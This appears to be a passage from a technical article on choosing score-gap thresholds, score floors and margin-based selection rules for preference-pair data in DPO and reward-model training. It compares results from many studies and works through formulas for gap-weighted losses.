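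Papers disagree on whether a tie-aware loss is worth the extra parameter to tune. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties corrects a bias in the estimated strength of preferences. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* argues that a separate probability for ties is useful for predicting football results but unnecessary for training a reward model, where labelling a tie as half a win is enough.

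A larger problem for judge-labelled data is that responses with equal scores often differ in quality. Chen and colleagues built their tied pairs to be nearly equal by the same measure they used to test translation quality. In Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, by contrast, the reference scores favoured one response in about 87% of GPT-5's ties, though sometimes only slightly. Marking all of those ties as equal would train the policy to ignore some real differences.

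## How large should the score gap be?

A gap threshold is useful because a judge's mistakes are more likely to reverse the order of two responses when their scores are close. But a higher threshold discards more pairs. A simple model of a noisy judge quantifies both effects.

### Label errors at each gap

Suppose a judge's score is the response's true quality plus a random error. For two responses to the same prompt, let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality and $g$ the difference between their scores:

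$$g = \delta + e_1 - e_2, \qquad \delta \sim N(0,\,2^2), \qquad e_1, e_2 \sim N(0,\,1^2)$$

In this hypothetical example, true differences have a standard deviation of 2 points and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The true differences have a variance of 4 and the two errors together have a variance of 2, so true differences account for only two-thirds of the variance in score gaps. A score gap of 3 therefore suggests a true difference of about 2.

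More precisely, once the score gap is known, the true difference has a normal distribution with mean $2g/3$ and variance $4/3$. The chance that the higher-scoring response is really better is

$$P(\delta > 0 \mid g) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2g/3}{\sqrt{4/3}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{3}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also shows how many pairs a threshold would keep if the developer drew two responses at random for each prompt.

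| Gap | Correct labels at exactly this gap | Pairs with at least this gap | Correct labels among those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 72% | 68% | 89% |
| 2 | 88% | 41% | 95% |
| 3 | 96% | 22% | 99% |
| 4 | 99% | 10% | over 99% |

A threshold of 2 discards more than half of the pairs and cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 5%. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 discards almost half of the remaining pairs, few of which are mislabeled.

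The calculation assumes that the errors are normal, independent and unbiased, and it ignores rounding. The results depend heavily on the two standard deviations. If the error in each score were 2 points instead of 1, the higher-scored response would be better only 66% of the time at a gap of 2, and it would take a gap of nearly 6 to reach 88%. If the responses were more alike, with true differences of about 1 point, the figure for a gap of 2 would be 79%. A threshold can't remove a systematic error, such as overrating long answers, because that error can also produce large gaps.

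Real labels become more reliable as the gap grows. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, by the gap between a reward model's scores. They had GPT-4 compare each pair 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time for the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time for the 20% with the smallest.

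For *COIG-P*, two postgraduate students checked 240 pairs with score gaps above 2 and approved 91% of them, with rates from 85% in mathematics to 95% in code and chat. The overall rate is close to the 95% in the table, though the students also required the chosen response to be correct. They did not check pairs below the threshold, so their result doesn't show how much the threshold helped.

### What the gap does to the trained policy

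More accurate labels should produce a better policy, other things being equal. He and colleagues tested this with their usual 8-billion-parameter policy and 0 to 9 scores from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They built three training sets of equal size, about 30,000 pairs each, with different score gaps. The table shows how many points each policy fell behind the best one.

| Score gap | Average of benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
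|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.29 | −3.35 | −0.2 |
| 2 or 3 | best | best | best |
| 4 or more | −5.42 | −7.42 | −11.8 |

The pairs with the widest gaps trained the worst policy, four points behind the one trained on pairs with a gap of 1. They should have trained the best if wrong labels were the main problem. The pairs with a gap of 1 did surprisingly well, given that more than a quarter of their labels would be wrong under the noise model. Either this judge is more accurate than the noise model implies, or DPO tolerates a fair number of wrong labels. The three groups ranked in the same order when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge.

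The advantage of moderate gaps over unfiltered data is smaller still. In a separate run with 14,000 pairs, He and colleagues restricted the gap to 2 or 3, and the average benchmark score rose by 0.45 points, from 42.15 to 42.60. Scores went up on two of the five benchmarks, went down on two and didn't change on one.

Raising the score-gap threshold leaves fewer pairs to train on. *COIG-P* tested different thresholds on 1,000 prompts, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the pairs that passed each one. Scores on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, generally rose up to a threshold of 2.0 and fell gradually beyond it. The fall could mean that wide gaps are harmful, or only that too few pairs were left.

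A more recent study found that varying the minimum score gap had little effect. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied an iterative form of DPO in which the judge scores the policy's own responses together with one from a stronger teacher model. Raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The win rate was highest at a gap of 3, though each gap was tested in a single run and a range of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance.

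The policy did about as well when trained on roughly 1% of the pairs. But the kind of pair also changed, because the teacher had written more of the chosen responses at higher thresholds. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge, so the evaluation may have favoured policies that learned to write like GPT-4o.

*RM-Distiller* (2026) also reports the best results at a minimum gap of 3, but for training a reward model. Each pair consists of a rejected response and a teacher model's improved version of it. The paper suggests that a low threshold lets in revisions that hardly improved the response, and a high one removes pairs with the subtle differences a reward model needs to learn.

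### Two results in favour of larger gaps

Other experiments found no penalty for large gaps, at least over the range they covered. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the *UltraFeedback* pairs into three groups by score gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose with the gap. However, about half of the pairs in this dataset have a gap below 1, so the top group probably includes many gaps that are not extreme.

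Lin and colleagues tested a filter that keeps the pairs with the largest reward gaps, which they call preference differences. They trained a reward model on the HH-RLHF pairs, used it to measure each pair's gap, and kept 40% to 90% of the data. For three models, they trained a new reward model on the filtered pairs, then used reinforcement learning. They also tried the filter with DPO. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset.

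| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, so the comparison with all pairs is biased in the filter's favor. The random subsets had a similar advantage, and the filter still beat them by 6 to 11 points. Results generally got worse when the filter kept less than about half of the data. The researchers think this happened because the remaining pairs were so uniform that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference.

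Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing than their experiment. If raters prefer one response with probability $p$, an ideal loss would count the pair with weight $p$ in one direction and $1-p$ in the other. A single label gives the pair full weight in one direction, which changes the loss by $(1-p)\,d$ for a reward gap of $d$. Lin and colleagues average these two factors separately, even though $p$ depends on $d$, and conclude that larger gaps bring smaller errors. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the error is zero at a gap of 0, peaks at 0.28 when the gap is about 1.3, and then shrinks. The argument therefore supports choosing large gaps over moderate ones, but not over very small ones.

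The filter's task may also have been easier than that of a judge's gap threshold. People supplied the labels and a reward model supplied the gaps, so the filter could remove pairs that people had labeled carelessly. When one judge supplies both the label and the gap, its mistakes affect both.

### Choosing the rejected response from many samples

Developers can also control the gap by choosing which response to reject. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled 200 responses to each *UltraFeedback* prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept seven per prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of four models and trained 84 policies with DPO.

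The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, when the chosen response was the best of the 200.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 SD below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
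| 1 SD above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 SD above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| No preference training | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |

All four models did best when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean. They did much worse with narrow gaps than with wide ones. When the rejected response was two standard deviations above the mean, three of the four models gained only a little from training.

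If the scores follow a normal distribution, the response closest to two standard deviations below the mean is about the fifth worst of 200. Using that response as the rejected one, instead of the very worst, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by 5 points, yet the average gap shrinks only from about 5.5 to 4.7 standard deviations. The problem may therefore be the very worst responses themselves rather than the size of the gap.

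That would also explain why pairing the best response with the worst gets less effective as the number of samples grows. For the same model, this method gave win rates of 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. With 400 samples, rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean gave a win rate of 49.1%.

Xiao and colleagues recommend a simple rule that doesn't require estimating a distribution: use the worst of five random responses as the rejected response and the best of all the sampled responses as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below, but the table suggests that this difference matters little for most of the models. With this rule, results improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to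 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Why a very wide gap can hurt

One explanation is that the policy learns very unequal pairs quickly and then learns little more from them. DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the policy's implicit margin. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses this to argue for better rejected responses, which keep the pair informative for longer.

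Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument but put the reward model's scores directly into the DPO loss, which doesn't contain them. Their conclusion depends on the extra assumption that the policy's own margin grows fastest on the pairs with the widest score gaps. The training curves fit that assumption, because the loss fell lowest on the pairs of best and worst responses. The policies trained on those pairs still did worse in the evaluation, which suggests they had overfitted.

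Fast learning can explain why wide pairs are wasteful, but not why they would train a worse policy than pairs with a gap of 1. If they do, the policy is probably learning the wrong thing from them. A response that scores far below the others may have an obvious fault, such as breaking off halfway or repeating itself. The policy can lower the loss by avoiding that fault, even if it rarely made that mistake before, and learn little about what separates a good answer from a decent one.

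The policy can also learn to recognise which model wrote a response. He and colleagues tested this with three datasets in which every pair contained one response from the policy's starting model and one from another model. The table gives the average of three benchmarks.

| Who wrote the chosen response | Average |
|---|---|
| Sometimes the starting model, sometimes another | 29.4 |
| Always the starting model | 23.4 |
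| Always another model | 15.9 |

The starting model averages 16.9 on these benchmarks, so training on the last dataset made it slightly worse. In that dataset the policy's own writing was always the rejected response, and DPO lowered the probability of everything typical of that writing. The test doesn't fully control for gap size, since the second and third datasets paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones and may have had wider gaps.

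Selecting for wide gaps can create the same problem by accident. In He and colleagues' pool of 17 models, Phi-3-mini averaged 3.6 out of 9, while the others averaged between 5.5 and 7.1. Phi-3-mini may therefore have written many of the rejected responses in pairs with a gap of 4 or more, which could account for part of the poor result. The researchers don't report which model wrote each rejected response.

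*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the gap in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses from the gap in quality between the two responses in a particular pair. It also cites earlier work in which pairing a stronger model's responses with a weaker one's improved the policy. So consistently taking the chosen and rejected responses from different models isn't always harmful, and the effect may depend on whether the rejected responses resemble the policy's own.

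Some developers train on pairs with very wide score gaps anyway. In the *Apertus 1.5* data, 93.4% of the pairs are at least 3 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5, so an upper limit below 3 points would remove most of the dataset.

### The score floor is a separate choice

To test the score floor, He and colleagues compared pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8, exactly 7, or at most 6, while keeping the distribution of gaps the same. The policy trained on the highest-scoring pairs beat the one trained on the lowest-scoring pairs by 9.35 points on average and by 17.1 on ArenaHard, a larger effect than any they found for the gap. This suggests that pairs scored 9 and 7 are better training data than pairs scored 3 and 1. In the run with 14,000 pairs, adding the floor raised the average by 1.36 points, three times the gain from restricting the gap.

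A high floor keeps the policy from learning to prefer poor answers, but it may also remove bad prompts. If the best response to a prompt scores only 6, the prompt may be confusing or far too hard for the models. The experiment changed the prompts along with the scores, so it can't separate these two effects.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, found a similar effect by sorting whole prompts. For each *UltraFeedback* prompt, they computed the average and variance of its four responses' scores. They set aside the highest-variance third of the prompts and split the rest into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The table shows Llama-3-8B's win rates on AlpacaEval in two experiments. One scored responses by their similarity to a GPT-4o answer and trained the model with DPO. The other used GPT-4's ratings and trained with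 SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model.

| Training data | DPO, similarity scores | SimPO, GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Low variance, high average | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Low variance, low average | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 5.0% |

The high-scoring third did nearly as well as the full dataset in both experiments. But with Mistral-7B and DPO, every dataset gave a win rate between 6.7% and 7.2%. Pang and colleagues also report that absolute quality made little difference in their *UltraFeedback* experiments. The floor therefore has a large effect in some settings and almost none in others.

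Current recipes set the minimum score in different ways. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses a minimum of 7 out of 10, which corresponds to 6 on the 0 to 9 scale, so some pairs it accepts would fall into He and colleagues' worst group. However, it uses a different judge, which may give lower scores to equally good responses.

Cardoso and colleagues make the required gap depend on quality. If the better transcription scores above 800 points but not above 900, the other must score at least 400 points lower. The idea is that a model can still learn from an imperfect chosen transcription if the rejected one is much worse.

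*CuratorKIT* (2026), a software tool for building training data, has a rule that conflicts with the evidence for high-scoring pairs. The rule requires the chosen response to score above a threshold, such as 0.7 out of 1, and the rejected response to score below it. On a 0 to 9 scale, that threshold is 6.3, so the rule drops a pair scored 9 and 7 because both scores are above it. It keeps a pair scored 7 and 6, even though the gap is smaller and the label less certain.

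In the sky example, where A scored 9, B and C scored 7, and D scored 4, the choice of rule completely changes which pairs are selected. Pairing the best response with the worst gives A over D. A rule based on He and colleagues' results, with a gap of 2 or 3 and a high floor, gives A over B and A over C instead.

### What a threshold throws away

How much data a threshold removes depends on how the scores are distributed. In He and colleagues' data, a threshold of 2 removes pairs with gaps of 0 or 1, the two most common gaps. In the *UltraFeedback* pairs that Pang and colleagues examined, even a threshold of 1 would remove about half of the data.

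When a developer makes only one pair per prompt, discarding a pair also removes its prompt. The threshold removes the very easy and very hard prompts mentioned earlier, as well as prompts whose responses differ but get the same score from the judge, which may be especially common in creative writing. It also removes more prompts as the policy improves and more of its responses score near the top.

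Some of these prompts may be among the most useful. He and colleagues scored five responses to each prompt and found that policies trained on prompts with a score variance of at most 1.5 outperformed those trained on prompts with a higher variance, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard. With five whole-number scores, a variance that low is possible only if the best and worst differ by 3 points or less. Scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 7 meet the variance limit, but a gap threshold of 2 would remove the prompt.

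Losing one kind of prompt can matter more than losing the same number of pairs at random. In *COIG-P*, 70% of the pairs come from chat prompts. Training one of the models on those pairs alone raised its AlignBench score only from 4.96 to 4.97, while training it on all the data raised the score to 5.37. This is another reason to check the threshold separately for each kind of prompt.

The best share of data to keep also varies between models. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) filtered *UltraFeedback* by the reference model's probabilities instead of a judge's scores. Mistral-7B did best with 70% of the pairs and Llama-3-8B with 31%, although the differences between neighbouring thresholds were small.

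Developers don't have to discard pairs that fall below the threshold. Pang and colleagues train with DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then use the chosen responses from the other 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning. The policy can then learn from a good response without also learning to prefer it to one that is nearly as good. This combination improved on plain DPO across three benchmarks. It also avoids a known problem with closely matched pairs, where DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

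## Why do some studies keep large gaps and others small ones?

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The experiments above used the score gap, the difference between two scores from a judge or reward model. Other studies select pairs by the implicit margin, which is computed from a policy's own probabilities. Papers call both "reward margins", so advice to keep large margins may not conflict with advice to keep small ones, although some of it does.

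### The score gap and the implicit margin

The implicit margin $m$ is the difference inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss:

$$m = \beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}$$

As before, $\rho(y)$ is the policy's probability for response $y$ divided by the reference model's.

The score gap, written $g$ below, is fixed once the judge has scored both responses. The implicit margin changes during training, because it measures how far a policy has moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. If training makes the chosen response four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of 8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin is 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.2. A negative margin means the policy has moved towards the rejected response.

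*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit margins with the reward model's score gaps on the *UltraFeedback* pairs and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs with a large implicit margin had a strongly negative score gap, meaning that the reward model gave a higher score to the response labelled as rejected. Implicit margins from two models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, correlated strongly with each other.

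The implicit margin is zero for every pair before DPO starts, so it can't rank them yet. Researchers who want to select pairs with it have to take it from another model or change the formula. They have done this in different ways, so even the implicit margins in different studies are not the same quantity.

### What each study keeps

Deng and colleagues keep pairs that have a large margin by every measure. They get the score gap from a reward model and the implicit margin from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they first train with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each margin $m_i$ into a rough probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then combine the probabilities:

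$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

The developer chooses the limits $L$ and $U$, and the clip function keeps the margin between them. Two probabilities of 90% combine to 99%, but 90% and 20% combine to only 69%. If either margin is at its lower limit, the combined probability is zero unless the other is at its upper limit.

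The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones by selecting 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets and training a 3-billion-parameter policy on them. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs selected | *UltraFeedback* | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9 | 84.3 | 46.5 |
| Largest score gaps | 91.2 | 82.3 | 66.3 |
| Score gaps near zero | 73.3 | 76.5 | 42.0 |
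| Most negative score gaps | 25.8 | 69.8 | 22.0 |
| Largest implicit margins | 89.8 | 92.3 | 30.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 77.1 | 81.3 | 43.0 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 37.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| Combined rule | 91.7 | 90.3 | 83.3 |
| All pairs | 81.0 | 92.0 | 36.8 |

Score gaps can be negative here because the labels came from GPT-4 or from people, not from the reward model. The combined rule was the only one that did well on all three datasets. Its advantage was smaller in a test with 6,000 *UltraFeedback* pairs and Llama-3-8B. In that test, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.3% for the implicit margin alone, 17.3% for the full dataset and 12.3% for random pairs.

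Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. They reason that DPO makes larger updates on pairs with small margins, as described above. They took the margins from a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training, then used the selected pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

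| Dataset | Smallest 10% of margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human votes on Reddit answers) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| *UltraFeedback* | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The gain over random selection is only about a point, which could be chance on any one dataset but is less likely to be on all four.

However, the policy being trained is a different model from the one that supplied the margins. Its own margin starts at zero on every pair, so DPO initially gives them all the same weight of 0.5. The argument about update size therefore works only if pairs that were hard for the first model also turn out to be hard for the policy. Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different selector models when training reward models, which suggests that this is at least partly true.

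Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, warn against hard pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, ranks pairs by validation loss, which is the loss on a pair held out of training, and trains on the easier half. It beat the other methods they tested on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin, so a high validation loss means a low margin. Selective DPO therefore discards the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep. Gao and colleagues argue that the right difficulty depends on the policy's capacity, and they found that larger models gained more from hard pairs.

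Qi and colleagues found that Selective DPO did no better than random selection on any of their four datasets, measured by length-adjusted win rate. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, while its designers had kept 50%.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use both measures but give them opposite signs:

$$M_{AP} = |g| - |m|$$

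They call this the alignment potential. It comes from the theory behind DPO, in which an ideal policy's implicit margin equals the true difference in reward, so the distance between the current policy's margin and that difference shows how much the policy still has to learn. Because DPO's implicit margin is zero before training, they replace it with one based on the log-probability per token that the untrained policy gives each response. They select the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential. Compared with a random 40%, this raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points for the two models they trained.

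### Two pairs, ranked three ways

Two pairs from the sky example, A over D (scores 9 and 4) and A over B (9 and 7), show how these rules differ. Suppose their implicit margins are 3 and 0.5. Each study would compute these margins differently, but using the same values makes the rules easier to compare. For the combined probability, the limits are −8 and 8 points for the score gap and −4 and 4 for the implicit margin.

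| Pair | Score gap | Implicit margin | Combined probability | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 5 | 3 | 97% | 2.0 |
| A over B | 2 | 0.5 | 68% | 1.5 |

*Less is More* puts A over D first because both of that pair's margins are large. Qi and colleagues' rule puts A over B first because that pair has a smaller implicit margin. Ranking by alignment potential also puts A over D first, but narrowly.

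That last result depends on how the two margins are scaled. Huang and colleagues divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset, then multiply the implicit margin by a weight chosen from values between 0.25 and 5. In the example, if both standard deviations are 1, any weight above 1.2 puts A over B first. They used weights of 1 and 2.5 in their selection experiments, so their rule could agree with either of the other two, depending on the weight.

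### A large score gap and a small implicit margin

Huang and colleagues' formula, alignment potential, suggests a way to reconcile the studies. A large score gap suggests that the label is correct, and a small implicit margin suggests that the policy still has something to learn, so the best pairs would have both. Their results support this, since selecting for either property alone beat random selection, and selecting for alignment potential beat both.

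The results in *Less is More* don't fit. Training on pairs with implicit margins near zero produced worse policies than training on random pairs on all three datasets, and worse policies than training on the pairs with the largest margins on two of them.

The likely reason is that the implicit margin there helps show whether a label is right, not what the policy has already learned. The margin comes from a small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset. When that model assigns a large margin to a new pair, the label agrees with the pattern in the rest of the data, which is evidence that the label is right, much like a second judge's opinion. The policy itself starts with a margin of zero on every pair because it hasn't learned any of them yet. An implicit margin can show what is left to learn only if it comes from the policy being trained, for example between rounds of iterative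 DPO.

A mislabelled pair can also have a low implicit margin. Suppose D's score of 4 is recorded as a 10, as in the earlier example of false tens. D over B then has a score gap of 3, but a model that correctly favours B might give the pair an implicit margin of −2.5. The pair's combined probability is 34% and its alignment potential is 0.5, so the rules based on those values both rank it last of the three pairs. Qi and colleagues' rule ranks the pair first because it sorts by signed margin, lowest first. They call negative margins undesirable because such margins indicate a reversed preference, but their method doesn't remove them.

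One of their results hints that this does harm. On SHP, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs with the smallest margins scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the smallest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the low score, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs. Many of the pairs with the very smallest margins may be mislabeled. A random 5% would have been a useful comparison.

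Gao and colleagues tested whether hard pairs are mislabelled by reversing the labels on the 40% with the highest validation loss. Performance improved only slightly, so they concluded that hard pairs are not necessarily errors. The test is weaker than it looks, because reversing the labels corrects the wrong ones but makes the right ones wrong. If half of the labels were wrong, half would still be wrong afterwards, and the policy would hardly change. The result rules out the possibility that most of the labels were wrong, but many still could have been.

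Alignment potential uses absolute values to guard against such errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the question was what Zulu soldiers are called, and the correct response was "No answer" because the text didn't include the name. The reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the distance between these two margins would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. With them, it is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the pair is unlikely to be selected.

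This works only when the policy's implicit margin is large. If the margin on the Zulu question had been zero, the alignment potential would have been 6.2 and the wrong label would probably have entered the training data. The rule also discards pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right, although these are the pairs the policy most needs to learn from. Huang and colleagues prove that picking the pairs with the greatest distance more than halves the number of training steps needed, but the proof assumes that the rewards are correct.

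None of this explains why *Less is More* and Qi and colleagues got such different results on *UltraFeedback*. In *Less is More*, training on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave a win rate of 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues found that the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins did slightly better than random ones. The models that supplied the margins may explain the difference. The *Less is More* model had trained on *UltraFeedback*, so a negative margin probably indicated a label at odds with the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues' model had been through preference training on other data, and its low margins may have marked unfamiliar pairs instead of mislabeled ones. It would be easy to retest Qi and colleagues' rule with the negative-margin pairs removed.

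### Putting the gap into the loss

When developers filter pairs by a score-gap threshold, they treat a pair just above it as fully reliable and a pair just below it as worthless. They can avoid this by keeping all the pairs and adjusting the loss for each one according to its score gap.

One way is to use soft labels. Plain DPO treats every label as certain. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, or MMPO, replace the certain label with a probability $q$ that grows with the score gap:

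$$q = \sigma(\lambda g), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the label becomes more certain as the gap grows. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the label probability is 73% for A over B and 92% for A over D. The loss is lowest when the implicit margin equals $\lambda g$, by the same calculation as for random labels on ties. Each pair therefore has a finite target margin, which is zero for a tie.

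The offset version of DPO, described earlier, keeps the label certain. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives its full formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha f(g)$$

Here $f$ is any increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the offset.

For reward models, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the strength of the preference. In the version for DPO, a pair with strength $k$ has the loss

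$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -k\log\sigma(m)$$

People compared two responses and rated the strength of their preference as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). A pair with strength 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair with strength 1.

DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, starts with a soft label but assumes that $q$ itself may be wrong. It uses the least favourable probability $\hat p$ within a set distance of $q$:

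$$\hat p = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big) & \text{if } m > 0 \\ \min\big(1,\; q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big) & \text{if } m \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the distance, and $\hat p$ replaces $q$ in the soft-label loss. The adjustment is largest when $q$ is 50% and zero when the label is certain, so the policy can be confident only where the label is confident.

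The next table compares these losses on the two pairs. The initial pull is how steeply the loss falls as the implicit margin rises from zero. The calculation uses $\lambda = 0.5$, an offset of half the score gap, the score gap itself as the strength, and $\rho = 0.1$.

| Loss | Initial pull, A over B | Initial pull, A over D | Target margin, A over B | Target margin, A over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
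| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit | no limit |
| Soft labels | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Offset | 0.73 | 0.92 | no limit | no limit |
| Scaled | 1.00 | 2.50 | no limit | no limit |
| DPO-PRO | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

All four alternatives give more weight to A over D than to A over B. Soft labels and DPO-PRO give every pair less weight than plain DPO does, which limits the damage from a wrong label. Offsets and scaling give pairs with large score gaps more weight than plain DPO does, so a mistaken score of 10 would do more harm.

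### What these losses assume about the scale

These losses make a stronger assumption than a threshold does, because they rely on the scale being right across the whole range of score gaps and not just at one point. Judges use their scales unevenly, so this assumption may not hold.

Using soft labels means assuming that each extra point of score gap adds the same amount to the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, whether the scores are 9 and 8 or 4 and 3. In the noisy-judge model from the previous section, labels were correct 72%, 88% and 96% of the time for gaps of 1, 2 and 3 points. The corresponding log-odds are about 0.9, 2.0 and 3.2, so the assumption holds well there with $\lambda$ close to 1. A different judge would need a different $\lambda$, which a developer could estimate from a sample of pairs with known winners.

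An offset also has to convert points into units of implicit margin, but the choice of $f$ gives some freedom. A logarithm, for example, would make the difference between gaps of 4 and 5 matter less than that between 1 and 2. The scaled loss weights a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, which makes sense only if ratios between strengths are meaningful. Doubling all the strengths would act much like a higher learning rate, but adding 1 to each would change the balance between pairs.

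DPO-PRO needs a probability, which a developer can get without scores by asking the judge to compare the same two responses several times and using the share of votes for each. The developer can also read the probabilities the judge gives to the two verdicts. If the probability comes from a score gap instead, DPO-PRO relies on the same assumption as soft labels.

### Whether the gap-weighted losses help

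The MMPO experiments compare soft labels directly with thresholds. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on *UltraFeedback*, with scores from GPT-4, and on SHP, where the scores come from readers' votes. These are the results on MT-Bench, out of 10:

| Training | *UltraFeedback* | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, all pairs | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| Plain DPO, lowest threshold | 6.93 (gap above 0) | 6.76 (gap above 1) |
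| Plain DPO, middle threshold | 7.03 (gap above 1) | 7.04 (gap above 2) |
| Plain DPO, highest threshold | 7.07 (gap above 2) | 7.08 (gap above 5) |
| Soft labels, all pairs | 7.53 | 7.23 |

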